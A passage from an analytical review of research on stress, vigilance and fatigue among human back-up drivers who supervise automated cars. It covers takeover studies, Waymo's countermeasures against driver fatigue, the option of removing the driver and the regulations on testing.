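But the two systems differed in more than how often they failed. Autopilot mostly drove on highways, while FSD Beta had to deal with junctions, cyclists and oncoming traffic. Tesla had also warned FSD Beta users that the system "may do the wrong thing at the worst time", and some of them saw themselves as testers. Some of the added stress could come from city streets or from that warning.

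Nordhoff and colleagues counted people who raised a subject in answer to open questions, so owners who didn't mention stress may still have felt it. The researchers recruited through Tesla forums and owners' groups, whose members are probably fonder of the cars than most drivers are. Even so, some participants found supervising FSD Beta so tiring that they took breaks from it or switched it off when it became difficult.

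The software they described is now more than four years old. If it now needs fewer takeovers, interviewing the same owners again would be a simple way to learn whether they had relaxed. The roads and the people would be similar, so the main change would be in the car.

### What a takeover does to the body

Bodily measures show how much of the stress could come from the takeovers themselves. In *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving*, Du, Yang and Zhou (2020) had 102 students supervise a simulated Level 3 car. Eight times, the students did a memory task for about 90 seconds until the car asked them to take over. Each request came four or seven seconds before the car would reach the hazard.

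Skin conductance rose after the takeover request and peaked five seconds later. It rose higher when drivers had only four seconds to take over, but that difference disappeared by ten seconds after the request. Larger responses were weakly correlated with more negative facial expressions, which suggests that some of the arousal was unpleasant.

Heart rate was less consistent. It rose by at least two beats per minute in 43% of the takeovers, fell by at least that much in 26%, and changed little in the rest. Increases were more common in heavy traffic (48% of takeovers) than in light traffic (38%), and that difference lasted until about 27 seconds after the request. Looking only at average heart rate could easily lead a researcher to conclude that takeovers have no effect.

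Suppose each takeover leaves a driver aroused for 30 seconds. At an average of 20 miles per hour, the owner who took over 43 times in 11 miles would have done so about every 46 seconds, and would hardly have settled down in between. A driver who takes over once in 40 hours would be aroused for about 0.02% of the time. Frequent takeovers alone can therefore keep a driver stressed. When takeovers are rare, any lasting stress must come mostly from something else, such as waiting, boredom or working conditions.

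Warning also affects the response. In *Effects of an Unexpected and Expected Event on Older Adults’ Autonomic Arousal*, skin conductance was higher when an automated vehicle stopped for an unexpected event than for an expected one, but heart rate did not differ significantly. The paper also describes an experiment in which skin conductance responses were larger when the warning before a takeover request was misleading or absent than when it was reliable.

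Both results show that surprise makes the event itself more arousing. The safety-signal account is about the hours before the event, which these measurements don't cover. *Classification of Drivers' Workload Using Physiological Signals in Conditional Automation* comes closer to testing that account. For five minutes, participants monitored the road from an automated car after the experimenter had told them that no takeover request could come. The researchers used the participants' readings from this period as a baseline. Comparing that baseline with readings from five equally uneventful minutes in which a request could come would show whether merely waiting for one is stressful.

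### Why the results conflict

Much of the conflict between these studies may arise because the drivers were doing different jobs, so both sets of findings may be right. The calmest drivers were on motorways or familiar commutes, and either could switch off the automation or had a professional beside them. The most stressed were using unfinished software in towns.

Workload depends heavily on the type of road and the driver's experience. In a 2017 study by Stapel and colleagues, cited by Heikoop and colleagues, 15 people supervised a Tesla for about 20 minutes. Drivers new to Teslas rated their workload at 25% on a fairly empty highway and 43% on a busy city ring road. Experienced Tesla drivers gave ratings of 10% and 24%, so their workload on the busy road was about the same as a newcomer's on the quiet one. These ratings don't measure distress, but they suggest that results from students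 on their first drive may be a poor guide to how a safety driver responds in the second year of the job.

Laboratory sessions are too short for rare takeovers, so researchers use frequent ones. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025), 57 people each took part in nine sessions, with a takeover request 30 to 60 seconds into each. After the first few sessions, they must have known that another request was coming soon. If a car failed once every 40 hours, someone driving it 30 hours a week would take about 12 weeks to experience nine failures. Results from experiments with frequent takeovers belong in the table's frequent columns, even if the researchers hope to learn about cars that rarely fail.

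People who can wait for a request also have a different task from people who must catch silent failures. The students in the experiment by Du and colleagues knew that they did not have to watch the road until the car alerted them, so silence told them they were safe. FSD Beta users had no such assurance, and neither do most safety drivers. If safety signals affect stress, averaging the two groups together would hide the effect.

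Professionals have more training than students in a simulator, but also more at stake. Among these professionals, the nine motorway drivers reported low workload, whereas nearly all the Chinese safety drivers said that supervising took more attention than driving. The Chinese drivers worked on city streets for months or years, and many feared blame for accidents. We can't tell from these two groups which of those differences mattered most.

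### The cases without direct evidence

Stress probably falls when takeovers go from several a mile to one every few trips. The Tesla interviews, the skin responses and the small motorway study all support this. It is much less certain whether stress keeps falling as takeovers become even rarer, because none of these studies compared occasional takeovers with very rare ones while keeping everything else the same.

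| Case | Closest evidence on stress | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, predictable | Du and colleagues: a request every few minutes in a simulator | Stress during the waits between requests |
| Frequent, unpredictable | Nordhoff and colleagues: owners using FSD Beta | A comparison on the same roads with a system that fails less often |
| Rare, predictable | None of these studies | Any measurement of drivers who can trust the car's silence for weeks |
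| Rare, unpredictable | Heikoop: two hours in a simulator without a failure | Drivers who have learned over months how rare failures are |

Research on vigilance has the same gaps, and they are harder to fill because researchers can see whether a driver catches a failure only when one happens. Drivers can report their stress, by contrast, after every shift, including the many without a takeover.

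In a suitable study, researchers would hire 80 people to supervise cars for 30 hours a week over eight weeks, which is long enough for habits to change, judging by the commuters. They would randomly assign 20 people to each of the four cases. The automation would fail about once an hour for half the drivers and about once in 40 hours for the other half. Half of each group would always get a warning and would know that they could rely on it. The rest would have to notice failures themselves. Everyone would have the same roads, pay, breaks and rules about blame.

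The researchers would have to stage the failures, and they could not safely stage dangerous ones on public roads. They could use a closed track, or mild faults such as heading for the wrong exit, with a hidden system ready to brake. But mild faults might not frighten anyone. In the experiment by Grillon and colleagues, removing the warning raised anxiety about a shock but not about a milder blast of air.

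Each driver would spend 240 hours at the wheel. Drivers in the rare-takeover group would face about six takeovers each, or 120 for a group of 20, which should be enough to detect a large difference in missed failures. If takeovers came once every 400 hours, the whole group would face only about 12. That would be too few to measure vigilance well, but the researchers could still measure stress on every shift.

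The most useful comparison would include only stints without a takeover. If failures came at random, averaging one an hour, about 37% of hour-long stints would still have no takeover, compared with about 98% if they averaged one every 40 hours. Any difference in stress would then come from drivers' expectations or the effects of earlier takeovers, not from a takeover during the stint.

If watching is the main source of stress, drivers without warnings should be equally distressed whether failures are frequent or rare, and more distressed than drivers with warnings. If drivers stop expecting failures, those with rare failures should grow calmer over the eight weeks and miss a larger share of them. If the stress comes mainly from not knowing when a failure will happen, drivers without warnings should be tenser during the drive and recover quickly at each break. If the main problem is having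 too little to do, both groups with rare failures should become bored and drowsy, whether or not they get warnings. If working conditions cause most of the strain, the four groups should differ very little, because they would all have the same employer.

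## Can the driver be helped, or should the role be removed?

Companies already employ back-up drivers and must decide how to look after them before anyone runs an experiment like that. The usual remedies rest on different assumptions about what is wrong with the job. For example, planting test failures might make a complacent driver more watchful but add to an anxious driver's stress.

In an unusually detailed account published by Waymo, Favaro and colleagues list twenty countermeasures against driver fatigue, which they present as practice built up over more than ten years of road testing. The list is better evidence of what a company can do than of what works, because a company that uses many measures together can't easily tell which of them helped.

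### Shorter stints and a second person

The overload and underload accounts both imply that stints should be short. In Vogelpohl's simulator study, rested drivers in the automated car were visibly fatigued within 35 minutes, so swapping drivers every half-hour should prevent much of the drowsiness. But most of the vigilance decrement comes in the first 15 minutes, and few employers would rotate drivers often enough to prevent it. If the safety-signal account is right, breaks should also ease anxiety.

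Waymo's framework adjusts breaks to how sleepy each driver feels. When drivers start or resume supervising, they rate their sleepiness over the previous five minutes on a nine-point scale. A driver who reports six or above should consider an extra break and then fill in the survey again. Favaro and colleagues advise employers not to treat the ratings as a measure of performance, because that would give drivers a reason to claim they were alert. This advice is sensible, but the ratings help only drivers who can tell they are sleepy. In Scanlon's study, drivers barely noticed a difference that the eye tracker detected easily.

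Waymo found several problems with relying on a second person in the car to notice the driver's fatigue. The second person sits beside the driver, facing forward, and can't see the driver's face properly. Drivers told the company that they took pride in not looking tired in front of a colleague, and were reluctant to report colleagues they liked. They timed their extra breaks to suit the other person. Some stopped judging their own fatigue and assumed they were fine until the colleague spoke up. A person whose only task is to watch the driver also has trouble staying vigilant.

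A colleague may still make the work less lonely, so adding one could reduce stress more than it improves detection. Waymo recommends that new drivers start in pairs and work alone only after an assessment, and then only with certain software releases.

Favaro and colleagues note that industry guidance allows less specialized training for people who test late-stage prototypes. They warn against relaxing fatigue precautions in the same way, because a more capable car gives its driver less to do. If either the underload account or the rarity account is right, a second person in the car is most useful late in testing, when the expense looks least necessary and companies may be tempted to cut it.

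### Cameras that watch the driver

Cameras don't rely on the driver or a colleague to report drowsiness honestly. In Waymo's framework, an in-car system tracks eye closure, eye movements and head movements. When it detects drowsiness or distraction, it alerts the driver, for example with a tone and a vibration under the seat, and may send video to several remote raters. Each rater independently scores the driver's drowsiness on a five-level scale. Eyelid closures of two seconds or more are a sign that someone is very drowsy. The raters also review video of drivers the system hasn't flagged, and they can't tell which videos were flagged, so the alarm doesn't bias their ratings. A supervisor may then suggest a break or, in serious cases, send someone to retrieve the car and driver.

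This deals with drowsiness and blatant complacency, such as watching a phone, but does little about a driver who is looking at the road and fails to act. Some systems are narrower, such as the one in *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023), which is designed to detect inattention to the road but not fatigue or drowsiness. According to the paper, a company's safety case, its documented argument that testing is safe enough, must account for how well human supervisors actually perform when the car fails.

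Some researchers hope to predict whether a driver is ready to take over. In *Exploring How Physio-Psychological States Affect Drivers' Takeover Performance in Conditional Automated Vehicles*, Wang, Wang and colleagues gave 42 drivers 21 takeover requests each and recorded their heart activity, breathing, skin conductance and eye movements during the two minutes before each request. Drivers who reported a higher workload took over more slowly, and those who trusted the car more took over better. The bodily and eye measures were linked to the quality of takeovers only indirectly, through workload and trust.

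The result for trust is surprising because earlier studies cited in the paper found that more trusting drivers took over later and came closer to a collision. But drivers in this experiment always got a takeover request with ten seconds' notice, so it was reasonable to trust the car. The same trust could be harmful in a car that sometimes gives no warning.

The situation on the road may also matter more than the driver's state. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) compared takeovers prompted by a pedestrian with takeovers prompted by a crash scene. Drivers either had no side task, held a conversation or did a memory task. The type of hazard affected the takeovers more than the side tasks did, and pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres. Monitoring only the driver with a camera therefore misses much of what determines how a takeover will go.

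The effect of being watched on stress is less clear. The working-conditions account predicts more strain when drivers can lose their jobs over footage. Waymo's framework begins with support and extra training, but a driver whose fatigue persists could be suspended from operating the cars. None of the trials described here measured distress from monitoring. A company could measure it by telling randomly chosen drivers that no manager would see their footage, then comparing their distress with that of drivers under the usual policy.

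Monitoring alone doesn't guarantee that drivers pay attention. The Google employees who tried the early highway system knew the company was monitoring them, and some still fell asleep for long periods.

### Questions, conversation and spoken signs

The obvious remedy for drivers who have too little to do is to give them a task. Waymo encourages its drivers to comment on the drive and label what they see. If they go too long without doing so, a voice prompt may, for example, ask a question about driving conditions that they answer by pressing a particular button on the steering wheel. A driver who misses the prompt gets another, and a second miss can lead to a call, an alert or live video monitoring. The company may vary the timing so that experienced drivers can't anticipate the prompts. Drivers can ignore any prompt if they need to attend to the road.

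The prompts therefore both rouse drivers and test whether they are awake. Favaro and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts improve alertness only briefly, which is why they repeat. Questions about the road may also be the wrong kind, since only general-knowledge questions helped Mishler and Chen's drivers. Waymo could test this by asking some drivers general-knowledge questions instead.

*Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) tested conversation in a real automated car. Drivers sat through seven monotonous three-minute laps of a test track, ready to take over when prompted. On the sixth lap, a talking agent spent two minutes asking them to observe and describe their surroundings. One conversation after about 15 minutes is a fair test of whether talking can rouse a bored person, but not of whether it would still do so for a safety driver who heard the same agent every day for months.

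*Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention* (Pi-Ruano, Fort and colleagues, 2024) tested speech that was part of the driving task. The 39 participants steered round a monotonous simulated motorway while the car controlled its speed. They had to take back full control if an electronic road sign showed a message about roadworks that required a lane change, and to respond when the car ahead braked. Hearing the sign's message as well as seeing it helped them process it, and seems to have kept them more vigilant for the rest of the drive. Because they were steering, they had more to do than most back-up drivers, so the benefit could be larger or smaller in a car that steers itself.

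It is doubtful whether these tasks reduce stress. In the earlier experiment, music relieved boredom during a watch but did not reduce distress. Prompts might even add to distress if missing one summons a supervisor.

### Handing back control

Another way to keep people engaged is to give the automated task back to them from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, using three half-hour sessions in a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel while an automatic routine checked the engines, and they had to notice when the routine failed. Everyone was bad at noticing these failures for the first 40 minutes.

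In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine checks from the automation for ten minutes. In a second group, only those who had been performing poorly did so. The control groups left the checks automated throughout. When the automation resumed, the first two groups detected significantly more of its failures than they had before.

Ten minutes of manual work could produce this improvement by relieving underload, reminding people that engines do malfunction, or refreshing the skills whose loss worried Bainbridge. But the manual work was the checking itself, so participants practised spotting the same malfunctions they later had to catch. Drivers who take the wheel for ten minutes practise steering and judging traffic, but not recognizing the car's mistakes, because the car isn't making any decisions. The benefit might therefore be smaller on the road.

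Periods of manual control might do more for stress, because they give anxious drivers some safe time and bored drivers something to do. The published summary of the 1996 experiment doesn't mention any measure of stress. Brian Hilburn, who studied the same kind of task-sharing, reports physiological data suggesting that it can help manage mental workload, which is different from stress.

Every change of control also creates a chance for confusion. A driver who hits a pothole and taps the accelerator may switch off the automation without noticing. Waymo's framework includes a second alert for drivers who show no sign of noticing the first. Saxby's students were still slow to react two and a half minutes after leaving automation, which suggests that drivers are less ready for a hazard in their first minutes at the wheel.

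### Planted failures

If the rarity account is right, making failures more frequent should help drivers catch them. Airports do something similar in X-ray screening, where software inserts pictures of weapons into the images of real bags, then tells the screeners whether they caught them. The screeners see more targets than passengers bring, and their employer learns how many they miss.

The ideal-observer formula gives an estimate of how much planted failures could help a driver. If a fairly noticeable failure (d′ = 4) occurs in one ten-second moment in 1,000, and misses and needless takeovers are treated as equally bad, the ideal observer catches 61% of failures. Adding nine planted failures per 1,000 moments, or about one every 18 minutes, raises the failure rate to about one moment in 100. If the planted failures look exactly like real ones, the observer lowers the threshold for acting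 and catches 80%, but needless takeovers rise from about one every 29 hours to one every three and a half hours.

All of this works only if the driver cannot tell a planted failure from a real one. A screener's software can insert a picture of a gun without endangering anyone, but making a car drift towards a barrier is dangerous, and a harmless imitation may be easy to recognize. Drivers who suspected a test might also wait to see whether the car corrected itself.

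Drivers could practice takeovers more safely in a simulator than on the road. In laboratory searches, Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, even once the feedback stopped. A company could give drivers a few minutes of simulated failures before each shift. It would need to test whether the effect lasted for an hour on a quiet road, because drivers there, unlike the people in the study, would keep getting feedback each time the car drove safely without their help.

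If the rarity account is right, drivers relax because they stop expecting failures. Planted failures would restore that expectation, making drivers more vigilant but also more stressed. Regularly catching them might offset the added stress by convincing drivers that they can cope. Repeated misses, especially ones that a manager could see, would probably make the stress worse.

### Telling the driver when to be alert

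The safety-signal account suggests instead giving drivers information to make takeovers predictable, which no other remedy here directly aims to do. A display could show how confident the software is, or warn of a difficult junction ahead. Drivers could then concentrate when it matters and relax the rest of the time, as the observers with perfect cues did in the air traffic experiment.

Most recent research concerns a simpler form of notice, the takeover request, and how early it should come. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that drivers vary too much for a fixed interval to suit them all. Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds in one analysis of 520 experimental cases, but only from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds in reports from four manufacturers covering 1,143 takeovers. A warning based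 on the average leaves too little time for the few people who take far longer than most.

Very early warnings can also fail, because drivers who can't yet see a problem may take the request for a false alarm. The review found that takeovers improve when drivers get somewhat more warning time than they need, but get worse when they get far more. It proposes predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a margin.

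Adaptive takeover time budgets can work only for takeovers that the car can foresee, such as those for roadworks or the end of a motorway (Liang, 2026, *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*). According to the thesis, the car needs an automated fallback when something suddenly enters the lane.

A warning can also tell drivers what to do. In *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* (2026), Berger, Damm and colleagues had 45 people watch driving videos and respond to cues. Some cues indicated whether the coming task was a lane change or a speed change, and others only that a task was coming. The informative cues made responses about 40 milliseconds faster. When an unrelated word task interrupted the takeover, the advantage shrank from 50 to 37 milliseconds. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels little more than a metre in 40 milliseconds,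 so an informative cue is worthwhile but won't make up for a driver's inattention.

### The trap in a good warning

A driver who learns to rely on warnings has less reason to watch when there are none. The driver is then unprepared for a failure that triggers no warning, and this is more likely when the warnings are usually good. A confidence display has the same weakness, because it may show high confidence even when the software has misread the scene.

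The warnings can still be worth having. Suppose a driver without them catches 80% of all failures, and a driver with them catches 95% of the failures the car warns about. If the car warns about half of its failures, the driver must catch 65% of the others to do as well overall. If it warns about 80%, catching 20% of the others is enough. But even if the total is the same, the missed failures may be more dangerous, because the ones the car can't predict are probably the more dangerous ones.

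Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019) tested silent failures in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns* (NDRTs are non-driving-related tasks). Thirty people supervised a simulated car on a motorway at 70 miles per hour for two drives of about 12 minutes each. In each drive, the automation switched itself off six times without an alarm. Each time, the steering wheel shifted by 0.2 degrees, the car began to wander, and a symbol on the dashboard changed. Participants read words aloud from roadside signs in both drives, and in one they also searched for upward-pointing arrows on a touchscreen in the centre of the car.

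Participants noticed all 360 failures, but the arrows task slowed their average response from about 1.5 seconds to about 2.2. (Judging by the paper's conclusions, these two figures are swapped in its text.) The extra 0.7 seconds is about 22 metres at that speed. Cars crossed into another lane 35 times with the arrows task and 15 times without it.

The perfect detection rate is encouraging, but it probably overstates how well drivers would do on real roads. Participants knew that the automation would fail, and it failed about every two minutes. They took 2.2 seconds to respond to the first failure of each type and 1.6 seconds to respond to the third, which suggests that they were learning to expect failures. If the automation failed once every 40 hours, a back-up driver would wait about 1,200 times as long between failures. The car's movement also gave participants some clue that the automation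 had failed, whereas a car that holds its lane perfectly but fails to detect a pedestrian gives no such clue.

The 15 lane departures without the arrows happened even though drivers were looking mostly at the road. Louw and colleagues point to a more worrying result from a test track, where Victor and colleagues had told drivers in detail what the automation could not do. More than a quarter of these drivers still hit a stationary car or a garbage bag while looking at it, so cameras that check where drivers look would not have detected a problem.

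The experiment did not measure stress, so it can't show whether drivers who expected silent failures paid for their readiness with anxiety.

### Waymo's decision to remove the driver

Google's 2012–13 trial persuaded its self-driving car project, later called Waymo, that better supervision was the wrong goal. By the end of the trial, every employee who took part had shown clear lapses of attention. The harm from longer sessions was evident within two weeks of regular use. Favaro and colleagues say the trial was one reason the project turned to Level 4 cars, which don't need a human fallback.

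The case for removing the role is that the problem the remedies above address gets worse as the car improves. This case is strongest for owners, who have little training, no one to rotate with, and nobody to schedule their breaks. The trial is good evidence about owners because its volunteers also had little training. It is weaker evidence about professionals, who have stricter rules and more to lose. Waymo also has a commercial interest in concluding that the role should be removed, because its business is driverless cars.

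Even if the finished product has no back-up driver, developers still need one during testing, because someone has to be there while they find out how often the car fails. Waymo still tests new software with people at the wheel, and Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* makes the same point about the industry as a whole.

A simple comparison shows when that person should leave. Let λ be the number of dangerous failures per hour, c the share of them that the driver catches, and g the number of crashes per hour that the driver causes by taking over needlessly. The driver makes the car safer only while

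λc > g

Suppose, using invented figures, that the car fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours and the driver catches 80% of the failures. The driver then prevents one crash every 1,250 hours. After years of improvement, the car fails once in 100,000 hours, and the driver, who has almost stopped expecting failures, catches 40%. The driver now prevents one crash every 250,000 hours. If the driver also causes one crash every 200,000 hours, the car would be slightly safer without a driver. The driver's contribution shrinks as the car improves because there are fewer failures to catch and the driver catches a smaller share of them.

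It is hard to know λ. To be 95% confident that a car fails less than once in 100,000 hours, a company would need about 300,000 hours without a failure, or roughly 200 years of work for one driver at 30 hours a week. Simulation can replace some of that driving, but developers may have to repeat part of it after a major software change. They will therefore need back-up drivers during the long period when takeovers are already very rare.

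### Letting the car be the back-up

Owners can also reverse the roles, so that the person drives and the automation is the backup. In *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020) had 91 students use a driving simulator for less than three minutes while doing a memory task on a laptop. Some supervised an automated car. Others drove by hand while an eye tracker monitored their gaze, and the car took control if they looked away too long. A fallen tree and a stalled motorcycle blocked the road at different points.

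The students who supervised the automation were more distracted, and more often failed to respond to the obstacles, than those who drove with or without the back-up. Among the supervisors, keeping a hand on the wheel helped. People found the back-up annoying when it intervened every time they looked away. They were happier with a version that also checked whether the car was about to leave the road or hit something, and that version was no less safe.

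This design avoids most of the back-up driver's problems, because people who are driving have something to do and can't get used to leaving the driving to the car. They could become complacent in a new way if they learn that the car will rescue them. Cabrall and colleagues therefore hid the back-up from some participants, with no obvious ill effects, but owners would presumably find out within weeks. The design is also no use to safety drivers, because their employers need to see how the automation drives.

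### Supervision from a distance

When a car has nobody at the wheel, people may still help it from elsewhere. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a remote team that assists the car if needed. These assistants can't steer or brake, and the car makes every driving decision itself.

Replacing the back-up driver with a remote assistant changes more than where the person works. An assistant who responds to requests doesn't have to catch failures the car doesn't report, and isn't hurt if the car brakes too hard. The rarity of requests also stops being a problem, because one person can serve many cars. If each car asks for help once in 40 hours on average, someone covering 40 cars gets about one request an hour and has only a 0.25% chance of getting none in a six-hour shift. If each request takes two minutes, there is about a 3% chance that another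 will arrive before it is finished. These figures wouldn't hold if a power cut turned off a whole city's traffic lights, because many cars would ask for help at once.

If the driver is removed, nobody catches a silent failure in time, so the car has to be good enough without a human fallback. Remote assistance can be used after the driver is removed, but it can't substitute for a safety driver before the car reaches that standard.

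A remote supervisor who must watch the road continuously and step in when needed has the same vigilance problem as a back-up driver, with a video delay and no sense of the car's movement. Being out of danger might make the work less frightening, but might also make it easier to stop paying attention. If the company still blames the supervisor for crashes, that source of stress remains.

### What the rules require

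The 2018 version of California's regulations for testing with a driver requires someone in the driver's seat who is monitoring the car and can take over immediately. Manufacturers must train their test drivers, and the state excludes people with poor driving records. Driverless testing requires a separate permit and a communication link to a remote operator.

Britain relies on a non-statutory code of practice for automated-vehicle trials, alongside ordinary traffic law. The driver or operator may be inside or outside the vehicle but must be ready and able to resume control. Under the code, organizations should train drivers and operators and make sure they stay alert.

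China's 2021 national rules are more specific. Safety drivers need at least three years' driving experience, a clean record on drink-driving and serious crashes, and training from the company running the test. They must stay in the driver's seat and monitor the car and its surroundings throughout. The car must also store video and audio of the driver from at least the 90 seconds before a crash or failure. These recordings help investigators but don't help the driver stay awake.

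Working hours are the weak point in protecting back-up drivers from fatigue. US limits on commercial drivers' hours cover Waymo's heavier test vehicles, but Favaro and colleagues treat those separately from its cars. They complained in 2022 that US and British testing guidance mentioned fatigue only briefly, in passages on driver monitoring. Employers therefore largely decide how long a driver's stint in an ordinary test car lasts.
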